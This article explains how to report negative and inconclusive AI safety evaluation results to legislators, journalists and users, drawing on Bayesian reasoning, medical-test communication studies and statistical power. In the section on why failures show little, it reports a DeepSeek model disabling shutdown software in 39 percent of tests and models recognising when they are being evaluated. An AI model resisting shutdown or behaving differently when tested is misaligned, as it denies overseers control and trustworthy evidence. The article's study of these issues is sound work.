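# Communicating inconclusive and negative AI safety findings to non-experts

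## The findings and the people who must read them

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. Many of these tests end without a clear answer. A finding is negative if the testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it, and inconclusive if their data fit both a danger large enough to matter and no danger at all. Legislators, journalists and the people who use the models must then interpret the result, though few of them have any training in AI testing or statistics. Communicating such findings means telling these readers which conclusions a test supports and which it does not, in words they can act on.

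### From the test to the news story

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and the capabilities discussed here are usually dangerous ones. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains for a general audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the common forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. Trials with human volunteers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The results of all these tests depend heavily on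 elicitation, which is the effort testers make (through prompts, tools, further training and time) to bring out the most a model can do.

Much of this testing stays inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), academics and independent groups also run tests. The independent groups work largely on the developers' terms. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Readers of its findings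 would want to know that, because testers in a hurry are more likely to miss something.

The developer then publishes a system card, a document that reports the safety tests on a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It groups many of its tests by capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses all these tests to reach a few short verdicts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" one for biology and chemistry.

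Few lay readers will get through the documents themselves. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long, and the accompanying safety report is 217. Even thezvi, who reads these documents for a regular audience, complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* of scores with "no way to tell what they meant". So most people learn about the results from the press.

One result from late 2026 shows how a finding reaches the public. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released that year to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI described the test on its blog, its chief executive spoke to The Guardian, and other outlets picked up the story. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five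 hours* repeated AISI's warning that the results show the models' minimum abilities, not their upper limits. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN, relaying The Guardian in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, reported reasons the results might overstate those abilities. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching it, so the test did not show whether the model could have stayed unnoticed. AISI thought on balance that the results understate what the models can do. Readers need both sets of caveats and AISI's overall judgement to interpret the 12 successes.

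### Four kinds of result

Twelve successes out of 12 is an easy result to report by the standards of this field, but four other kinds of result are harder. The examples below are invented.

*A trial with no significant difference.* Forty volunteers plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half can use an AI model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Six of the 20 with the model succeed, against four of the 20 without it. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so the researchers report no statistically significant difference. The confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a success rate about 17 percentage points lower with the model to about 37 points higher. The trial is therefore inconclusive, although "no significant difference" sounds like a finding that the model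 doesn't help.

A team has four days to test whether a model can break into a practice network, and the model fails in all 30 attempts. But the team never connected the model to the hacking software a real attacker would use. The finding is negative, but the elicitation is doubtful, so nobody can say how much of the failure is due to the model and how much to the testers.

*A danger that testers could not rule out.* A model might match specialists on a written exam about viruses, but no one knows whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory, and a trial to find out would take a year. The developer cannot show that the model falls below the capability threshold, so it makes a precautionary classification, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several large developers released models with extra safeguards for similar reasons in 2025.

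*Widely spread probability estimates.* In a hypothetical survey, ten researchers estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average is about 22 percent and the median is 7.5 percent, so two accurate summaries differ almost threefold, and neither shows how widely the answers vary. Real opinion is similarly divided on whether people could lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues attribute the division to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

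### Why failures show so little

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but even many failures seldom show that it cannot. This asymmetry underlies all four kinds of result. A developer who wants to rule out a danger has to prove that a model cannot do something, and so does a researcher who wants to conclude from a small trial that there is no effect. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe remain wide partly because no test of today's models can prove what later ones will be unable to do.

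When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, illustrates this with the game Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first seemed unable to play it. Then researchers built scaffolding, which is software that surrounds a model and feeds it information and tools, and the same GPT-4 model was able to play.

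Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. Performance depends heavily on the test examples and the wording of the prompt. Some models also do better with more computing power per question, so their effective abilities can grow after testing ends. And models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not last. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Beijing's Fangcun AI met this last problem when it tested a DeepSeek model. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when it was instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise the evaluation, so both figures might be different in normal use.

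How little a clean result shows depends on how common the harm would be, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and testers want to know which. They send *n* prompts and get no harmful answer. The odds that the model is the worse of the two then shrink by the factor

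((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

The table applies this formula to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The calculation assumes that the testers started at even odds.

| Harmful answers from the worse model | Harmful answers from the better model | Chance that it is the worse model after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
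| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

The clean result is good evidence in the top row but almost none in the bottom row. Kaur compared eight existing test suites against this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Negative findings have value. If a harm would be common, a test that finds no failures can even be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1 in 100 and with 520 prompts, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence about which of the two rates is right. But whether any method could make the model produce the harmful output is a separate question. For rare harms, a test with no failures barely changes the odds on that question, however many prompts it uses. One reproduced success in eliciting the output, from a method that gives a false alarm one time in 20, multiplies those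 odds by 20.

The value of a negative finding depends on the test's detection probability, the chance that it would have found the danger if it were there, compared with how often the same test would raise an alarm over a safe model. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a skilled attack campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failure of that campaign is worth about as much as 4,400 clean answers if harm occurs once in 1,000. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials. A model that detected the test and behaved well throughout would break that assumption, and the extra prompts would then add much less evidence.

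Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, relay the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. Righetti also holds that a model which fails such a test is probably safe with respect to that risk. This seems right if the test is easier than the real crime and the testers drew out the model's full ability, but the second condition is often in doubt. AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

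### The readers and their decisions

A legislator has to decide whether to pass a rule now or wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a rule made too early may do nothing or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The right response to a finding also depends on who has to prove what. Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a measure such as a pause. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this approach with proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. If a developer could not rule out a danger, that would be enough to hold a model back under a rule requiring evidence of safety, but would not settle the matter under one requiring evidence of danger. A legislator therefore has to know which rule is in force to tell what the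 finding requires.

A journalist decides whether a result is news, what to say in the headline and which caveats to keep, often on the day a long system card comes out.

A user must decide whether to rely on the model, and for what. Someone who wants help with a letter can ignore most of a system card, but a firm about to let an AI agent work freely on its files should care a good deal whether the tests covered long tasks or only single questions. The Zero Energy result mattered to any organisation with a network, not only to the model's customers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

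Other people may never use the model but are still exposed to the risk. Engadget mentions that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. People who depend on such services have little say over which models companies release, but they can decide whether to take their own precautions and whether they are willing to have their representatives accept that level of risk for them.

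Anything written for these readers should be honest and usable. It is honest if it leaves the reader believing neither more nor less than the evidence supports, and usable if the reader can tell what it implies for a decision.

For the trial with 40 volunteers, the summary "The model gave no significant help" is accurate, but many readers will conclude that the model is harmless, which the trial cannot support. "The results were inconclusive and more research is needed" avoids that mistake but doesn't help a legislator who must vote next week. A better version is longer, and an editor will want to cut it: "People with the model did slightly better, but the trial was too small to show whether the model helps a lot or not at all. The result neither justifies dropping safeguards nor shows that the model is dangerous."

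Honesty in this sense depends on what readers come to believe, so a literally true statement can still fail this standard if it misleads them. To check for this, writers need evidence on how lay readers understand such statements, because rereading their own words is not enough. Most of that evidence comes from experiments outside AI.

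## How lay readers take missing evidence

Judging how badly people misread a clean test requires knowing the correct reading. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how far a clean result should lower the probability of danger, depending on the test's chance of catching a real danger.

### What a clean test should do to a belief

Suppose a reader thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of having some dangerous ability. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 80 harmless. The test never gives a false alarm, so all 80 harmless models pass. If the test has a 50 percent chance of detecting the ability in a model that has it, it catches 10 of the dangerous models and misses the other 10. That leaves 90 models with a clean result, 10 of them dangerous, so a model with a clean result still has about an 11 percent chance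 of being dangerous.

In general, if *p* is the reader's starting probability and *d* is the detection probability, the probability of danger after a clean test is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Detection probability | Dangerous models that pass (of 20) | All models that pass (of 100) | Chance of danger after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 18% |
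| 50% | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2% |

The top row covers tests that could not have found the danger and cases where nobody ran a test. In both cases, readers should keep the belief they already had. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain Bertrand Russell's teapot this way. Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to see from Earth. We would have no evidence of it whether it was there or not, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's belief.

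In the other rows, the clean result does lower the probability of danger, so the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, give the counterexample of someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books and concludes that the keys are elsewhere. Astronomers gave up on Vulcan, a planet supposed to be disturbing Mercury's orbit, for the same kind of reason. Brown and Key argue that the inference is sound if the method is good and one could reasonably expect to find something if it were there. They also note that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the saying in 2002 to dismiss the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

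Brown and Key's own main example is more contested. They hold that fish feel no pain, because nobody has found in fish brains the circuitry that pain requires in other animals. Critics reply that some unidentified region of the fish brain might serve the same function. The dispute is about detection probability, meaning how likely a search for the known circuitry was to reveal pain that works in some other way. Arguments over AI tests often have the same form, with one side pointing to the failed attempts and the other to methods nobody tried.

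A reader's conclusion should also depend on how likely they thought the problem was before the test. If a test that would catch the problem 50 percent of the time when it is present finds nothing, a reader who began at 50 percent should end at 33 percent, and one who began at 1 percent should end at 0.5 percent, even if they agree about how good the test is.

False alarms weaken a clean result slightly. If the test with 90 percent detection also flags one harmless model in ten, a clean result leaves a 2.7 percent chance of danger instead of 2.4. Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt could catch a danger the first one missed. Two independent clean tests, each with 50 percent detection, lower the reader's estimate of danger from 20 percent to about 6. But if testers forgot to give the model the right tools, running the same test again adds almost no evidence.

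In practice, nobody knows the detection probability exactly, even for a very widely used test. The Conversation reported estimates that PCR tests, the standard laboratory tests for COVID-19, missed between 1.8 and 58 percent of infections. If someone had a 20 percent chance of being infected before the test, a negative result would lower that chance to somewhere between under 0.5 percent and about 13 percent, assuming no false alarms. Testers of AI models usually have less information about how often their tests miss a problem.

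### When people weigh an absence sensibly

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Their stock example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some arguments of this form are good and that the bad ones are merely weak. For example, a drug that has shown no side effects in many proper safety trials is probably safe. In their experiment, people found such an argument more convincing when it was based on 50 tests than on one, as Bayes' theorem implies they should.

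In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) tested whether people also respond to cues less obvious than the number of tests. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues in which one character tried to persuade another, for instance that privatising public transport was beneficial. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. Arguments with a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those with an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaged 3.21. The difference between positive and negative arguments was much smaller, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27 respectively.

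That small preference for positive arguments is reasonable. Starting from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one if the test is better than chance and is more likely to clear a harmless case than to catch a dangerous one. Capability evaluations usually fit this description. A model seldom breaks into a network by accident, but a capable one may well fail because it lacks the right software.

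In a second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, Hahn and colleagues varied how complete a record was. They illustrate the idea with a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone has replied to the invitation, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied, the report is no evidence either way. The experiment used a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. When the catalogue did not list a book as missing, participants rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf 6.16 out of 10 on average. Arguments of the same form averaged 3.36 across all four records. Participants were rightly judging how likely each record was to mention the thing in question.

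Expectation matters in the same way when people look for patterns in data. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) varied how strongly people should expect an event to be missing, and asked them whether its absence was a coincidence or a real pattern. People took an absence more seriously the more surprising it was, and their judgements fitted a simple Bayesian model.

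So ordinary people can reason well about missing evidence if they know who looked, how thoroughly, and whether the search would have found the evidence if it existed. The participants in Cardiff had the relevant facts and knew that something was missing, but newspaper readers often lack those facts and don't realize that anything is missing. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) reviews evidence that people notice what is present more readily than what is absent, and often overlook missing information unless someone guides them to it. A reader may therefore never ask whether the testers gave the model proper tools, because the article doesn't mention tools.

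When people do notice that evidence is missing, they tend to guess what it would have shown. In the seven experiments in *Sense-making under ignorance*, participants considered explanations for which one piece of evidence was unavailable. They guessed at that evidence, sometimes from irrelevant cues, and then reasoned as though the guess were a fact. Someone who reads that a laboratory "tested" a model might similarly assume the test was thorough. This is conjecture, but it suggests that writers shouldn't count on readers to treat an unmentioned detail as unknown.

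People who publish test results often leave out information that readers need. The survey *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests* found that only 8 of 23 sites explained that a negative virus test does not rule out infection. None gave the probability that a person with a negative result was uninfected, which is the number a buyer would want.

### Two meanings of "no evidence"

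The phrase "no evidence" leaves out the information that made people in these experiments reason well. In a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander collected headlines from the COVID-19 pandemic to show that journalists use the phrase both for plausible claims that nobody has studied and for claims they consider false. Early in the pandemic the public read that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, and later that there was none linking the virus to indoor dining. Transmission and the link to dining were both plausible at the time, nobody had yet done the studies, and both turned out to be real. The public also read that there was no evidence that vaccines had killed 45,000 people, by which the writers meant that the claim was false. A reader who had learned from the earlier headlines that claims with "no evidence" often turn out to be true would not find the vaccine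 headline very reassuring.

Alexander doubts that any single definition could fix the phrase "no evidence". If evidence means published studies, there was none that parachutes prevent injuries, as a tongue-in-cheek medical paper once pointed out, but there is plenty for homeopathy, since he can point to 90 peer-reviewed studies in its favour. Nobody has ever published evidence that Henry VIII had a spleen. Sensible people still believe that parachutes work and that Henry had a spleen, and they disbelieve homeopathy, because of what they already knew, which the phrase "no evidence" doesn't convey.

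The same problem arises with AI. "There is no evidence that this model can help an amateur make a biological weapon" would be accurate if a large, careful trial had found no help, and also if nobody had run a trial. For the reader who started at 20 percent, a negative result from a test with a 90 percent detection rate would justify lowering that belief to about 2.4 percent. With no test, it would stay at 20 percent, roughly eight times higher.

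Some advice meant to prevent overclaiming runs into the same problem. Martin Burton (2016), writing for the health-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, invents a trial in which 40 people take either a drug for night vision or a dummy pill. One person in each group of 20 can see in the dark. Burton warns against concluding that the drug does not work, a mistake that trained researchers make too, and recommends saying "we did not find any evidence that the treatment worked". This is better than a flat denial because it indicates that someone looked, though an editor who shortens it to "no evidence that drug works" removes that information. But Burton's sentence would be just as true of a trial with a million people in each group, after which he would be content to say that, for practical purposes, the drug does nothing. Readers also need to know how large the trial was.

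Alexander bases his case on headlines and his reasoning about them, and he did not measure what readers took the headlines to mean. The phrase is clearly ambiguous in use, but his examples don't show how many people pick the wrong meaning or which way they usually err.

### Taking "nothing found" to mean "safe"

Research on medical tests gives a better idea of how often people make mistakes. None of the experiments below used AI safety findings, so applying their results to AI means inferring from medicine.

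In *Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results*, Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues (2022) asked 1,200 UK adults to imagine that they had no symptoms and had taken a rapid COVID-19 test. Of those who read only that the result was negative, 45 percent chose the statement "I am not infectious" over the correct answer, "I am most likely not infectious". The figure was 28 percent among people who also read that they were likely not infectious when the test was done, and 10 percent when a further sentence warned that there was still a chance they were infectious. Some participants may have simply matched words, because the correct answer closely resembled the statement that they were likely not infectious. But the warning did not repeat that wording, and the figure still fell from 28 to 10 percent when it was added.

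Batteux and colleagues illustrated the risk with a population in which 1 percent were infected and a test that caught half of infections. With those figures, about one person in 200 with a negative result would still be infected. Someone who answered "I am not infectious" was wrong to be certain but close to right about the probability. The same mistake is much more serious when the starting probability is high or when a single missed case could do enormous harm, as is true of the dangers many AI tests look for.

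People make this mistake about other tests too. Batteux and colleagues cite cancer-screening research in which 43 percent of people believed that a normal smear test meant they definitely did not have cervical cancer. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with patients who had developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. They recalled taking the result as "an all clear" and not questioning its reliability when the letter came. Some acknowledged, on reflection, that the screening materials had told them to stay alert for symptoms. Their accounts show how patients experience this misreading, but not how common it is, because all of them had developed cancer.

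People more readily expect false reassurance in others than in themselves. In *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, a focus-group study, most participants thought a negative result might lead other people to put off seeing a doctor, but fewer thought they would do so themselves. A legislator or journalist who feels immune to false reassurance is therefore a poor judge of whether a text produces it.

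*How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?* (Recchia, Schneider and Freeman, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,744 UK adults in the autumn of 2020. Every participant read about John, whose symptoms alone gave him a 50–50 chance of having COVID-19. Half then learned that his PCR test was positive, and half that it was negative. Some read nothing more. The others read an explanation from an official British, American or New Zealand website, or a version of the British text that the researchers had altered to make the uncertainty explicit. All participants then estimated the chance that John had the virus and said whether he should self-isolate.

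After a negative result, the correct estimate was about 24 percent. The average answer was 38 percent, so people on average overestimated the chance that John was infected, and the explanations made no detectable difference to that average. An average can hide a minority who are far too confident, though, and the wording did seem to affect the size of that minority. The British text said that a negative result "means the test did not find coronavirus", which is true but leaves out how often the test misses an infection. Across positive and negative results, 20 percent of its readers answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, compared with 12 percent of those who read no explanation and 6 percent of those who read the New Zealand text, which discussed the test's errors at length.

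Participants who had read about a negative result showed a similar pattern when they said what John should do. He was ill and still had about a one-in-four chance of carrying the virus, so the safe answer was that he should isolate.

| Explanation that came with the negative result | Completely disagreed that John should isolate |
|---|---|
| British text, with no mention of errors | 17.4% |
| None | 11.0% |
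| British text with uncertainty added | 8.9% |
| American text, which added "probably" | 5.1% |
| New Zealand text, with a long account of errors | 3.8% |

Recchia and colleagues did not plan the analyses of these extreme answers in advance, and the difference between the British text and no explanation was not clear-cut for this question. The scenario was also hypothetical. The result still matters to anyone who writes about AI tests, because a bare, accurate sentence about what a test found may leave more people certain than a franker account would. A writer who checked only the average reader's belief would miss this effect.

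Better understanding does not automatically change what people do. In the study by Batteux and colleagues, almost everyone expected to keep following the rules whatever message they had read, perhaps because England was in lockdown. *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* describes a randomised experiment in which a clearer format helped people understand a test's accuracy but did not significantly increase their intention to isolate. Intention to isolate was still higher with the clearer format in every scenario, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of understanding on behaviour.

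There is good evidence that a sizeable minority of people take a negative medical result as an all-clear. It is unknown whether the same share would do so with an AI finding. The share could differ because patients have a personal stake in believing good news, while readers of AI news may have no such stake or may distrust the company that reports the result.

### Taking "uncertain" to mean "worthless"

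John's case also shows the opposite error, which is giving a negative result too little weight. Participants began with a stated chance of 50 percent and should have lowered it by 26 points after the negative result, but on average they lowered it by 12. They also undervalued positive results, putting John's chance of infection at 73 percent when about 93 was correct. Part of the error may come from people who had no idea and chose the middle of the scale, as about a quarter of all participants did. If a quarter of those who read of a negative result answered 50, the rest averaged about 34 percent, still above the correct 24. Many people seem to have known that the test was imperfect and discounted its results too heavily.

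Some people go further and dismiss an imperfect test. *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England* quotes one person who wrote that a negative test "proves nothing" beyond a probable lack of infection at the time. Another refused to take part, pointing out that a person can test negative one day and positive the next. Because people choose whether to post, these comments show that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

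If a reader believes there is a 20 percent risk of a problem, a clean result from a test that detects the problem 90 percent of the time should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. A reader who ignores such results will keep overestimating the risk, may support restrictions that the facts do not justify, and will learn nothing from the next good test.

All these people were reacting to clear results from imperfect tests, whereas an inconclusive result does not point either way. Medicine has a close parallel in the genetic variant of uncertain significance, where a laboratory finds a change in a patient's gene but cannot tell whether it raises the risk of disease. The patient should leave their estimate of the risk roughly where family history and other evidence had put it. A patient might mistakenly forget about the variant or treat it as a diagnosis. The COVID-19 experiments cannot show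 which mistake is more common, because every participant read about a definite positive or negative result.

The idea that lay readers will dismiss an inconclusive AI finding as worthless is therefore only a plausible conjecture. Dismissing even the invented trial of 40 volunteers would be a mistake. The trial could not show whether the model helps, but the upper end of its confidence interval was a 37-point advantage for people with the model, which does not fit a model that turns nearly every amateur into a competent technician.

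### Taking uncertainty as a sign of concealment

Some readers may think that testers who admit to uncertainty are hiding something. The nearest evidence concerns people who say nothing. Young and colleagues asked 325 British adults to read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a new tax policy had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, and was asked either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street.

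Participants generally inferred that the true answer was the one the politician would not have wanted to give. They were more suspicious when the politician was well informed, and also when lying would have carried a penalty. A minister who knew that the policy had worked would be glad to say so, but a junior colleague who says nothing may not know. The researchers' Bayesian model, using estimates from a separate group of 49 people, predicted the average answers closely, although there were only eight averages to predict.

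An AI developer is in a similar position to the minister. It wants its models to look safe, knows more about them than outsiders do and could face consequences for lying. If a system card left out a test that appeared in the previous one, an attentive reader could reasonably suspect a bad result. Weak praise may also raise suspicion. Ulrike Hahn has studied how it can lower people's opinion of someone, and explains the effect by what they expected a favourable report to include. A reference that mentions only a candidate's punctuality and politeness raises doubts about their work. A safety report that praised a model's politeness but left out its knowledge of pathogens might raise similar doubts, if readers noticed the omission.

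There is little evidence that openly stating uncertainty, as opposed to staying silent, makes readers suspicious. In the trial by Recchia and colleagues, readers of the New Zealand text rated the test result slightly less trustworthy than readers of the British text did (4.81 against 5.10 on a seven-point scale), but the difference had not appeared in a pilot study. Both groups were rating the result itself, which was less certain than the British text implied. Participants also didn't know which government had written the explanation, so they could not have accused it of a cover-up.

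By contrast, Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Wegwarth and others in which people preferred COVID-19 messages that stated the uncertainty openly. After their pilot, Recchia and colleagues wondered whether texts that said little about reliability made readers wary, but their main trial did not support this. On present evidence, writers have little reason to leave out a caveat for fear of looking evasive.

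An extremely suspicious person can treat missing evidence as proof of guilt. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* retells an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. When a questioner at a congressional hearing in February 1942 pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, the California politician Earl Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all. But loyal citizens commit no sabotage either, so its absence was at least as likely without a plot as with one and could not be evidence of a plot.

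A suspicious reader of AI tests can reason the same way and conclude that a model which passed must be hiding its abilities. The worry has some basis, because some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. But if harmless models always pass, a pass leaves the probability of danger at 20 percent, as in the top row of the table, even if a dangerous model would fool the testers every time. A pass could raise that probability only if the test flagged harmless models more often than dangerous ones.

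## Reporting a trial that found no significant difference

Researchers who compare people with and without an AI model usually start by asking how surprising their results would be if the model made no difference. The p-value measures that surprise, and by convention a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A result can be nonsignificant because the model doesn't help, or because the trial was too small or its results too scattered to show that it does. A writer who wants to inform lay readers therefore has to work out from the numbers how large an effect the trial ruled out.

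Many scientists skip that step. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding of their own. They estimate that researchers took the finding to mean there was no effect in 76 to 85 percent of such articles, and explicitly raised the possibility that they had missed a real effect in only 4 to 8 percent. Their count is strict because it treats even soft phrases such as "the groups were similar" as claims of no effect. Three earlier counts, two of them more lenient, ranged from 38 to 72 percent.

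The error spreads when other people summarise the finding. In Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), the Oxford researcher Jakub Tomek describes how "we did not detect a significant difference" becomes "there was no difference" in later papers. The same article contains a claim that became stronger in the retelling. It reports that about half of research papers and conference presentations contain the mistake, citing Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner's *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026). A University of Oxford news item gives the same figure "according to sources", but the published paper doesn't contain it.

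One reader objected in a comment on the article that trained scientists can interpret the statistics regardless of how the authors describe them. Tomek replied that people often skim, and that later papers repeat the claim without the numbers. Lay readers are at a greater disadvantage than scientists because they seldom see the numbers.

### How small an effect the trial could have caught

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if the true effect has a given size. A trial that is almost sure to detect a huge effect may still be likely to miss a modest one. In the invented trial of 40 volunteers, suppose the model really doubled the success rate, from 20 to 40 percent. By the usual approximation, the trial had only about a 28 percent chance of detecting this. It would have missed even a rise from 20 to 50 percent about half the time. To have an 80 percent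 chance of detecting the doubling, the researchers would have needed a little over 80 people in each group instead of 20.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned doctors about weak trials, which were common in medicine at the time. One trial it describes compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation reported with the trial had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of finding the difference that doctors would have cared about. A trial of two identical treatments would produce a significant result by luck about as often. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were consistent with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

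Altman and Bland wanted researchers to stop calling such trials "negative", because the word implies that somebody has shown there is no difference. "Inconclusive" is the accurate word for the bleeding trial.

Several inconclusive trials can also give a conclusive answer when their results are combined. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five showed a significant effect, and a tally of wins and losses would have suggested that the drugs usually fail. When researchers combined the data, deaths were 22 percent lower with the drugs. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to recognise the treatment's value because most of the individual trials had found no significant effect. The same could happen with AI if people count trials that "found nothing" instead of pooling their results.

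### What the interval rules out

Researchers use power mainly to plan a trial. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide, because it shows which effects the data have made implausible. In the trial with 40 volunteers, the interval ran from 17 points worse with the model to 37 points better. A writer can report that the trial makes a gain of more than 37 points unlikely, but leaves open both a doubling of the success rate and no gain at all.

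Whether that is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Medical researchers can sometimes measure this. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, give the example of back pain that patients mark on a 100-millimetre line. Patients begin to call themselves "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the mark moves by about 9 millimetres, so they would not notice the benefit of a treatment that moves it by 2. Without such a threshold, two people can disagree about whether the same interval is reassuring. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticised one trial's conclusion that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The interval included a reduction in risk of 18 percentage points, which some parents might well think worth an operation.

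An equivalence test makes this judgement explicit. Tomek and colleagues recommend the version known as two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose a bound, Δ, below which they would regard any difference as negligible. They then try to reject two claims: that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction, and that it is at least Δ in the other. If *D* is the difference they observed and *SE* its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces), they need both

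(*D* − Δ) / *SE* < −1.645  and  (*D* + Δ) / *SE* > 1.645

Chance alone produces a value beyond 1.645 in a given direction 5 percent of the time. If both conditions hold, the researchers can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests leaves out 5 percent at one end.

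Suppose a safety team decides that a gain of less than 5 percentage points would be negligible. The table shows the test's results for the trial with 40 volunteers and for two larger, invented trials.

| People in each group | Success with and without the model | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% and 20% | −12 to +32 points | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 21% and 20% | −2 to +4 points | Any difference is too small to matter |
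| 10,000 | 22% and 20% | +1 to +3 points | A real difference, but too small to matter |

On a conventional test, neither of the top two rows would show a significant difference, but only the middle one supports the sentence "the model makes no difference that matters". The bottom row would show a significant difference, and a headline writer might find it the most alarming of the three.

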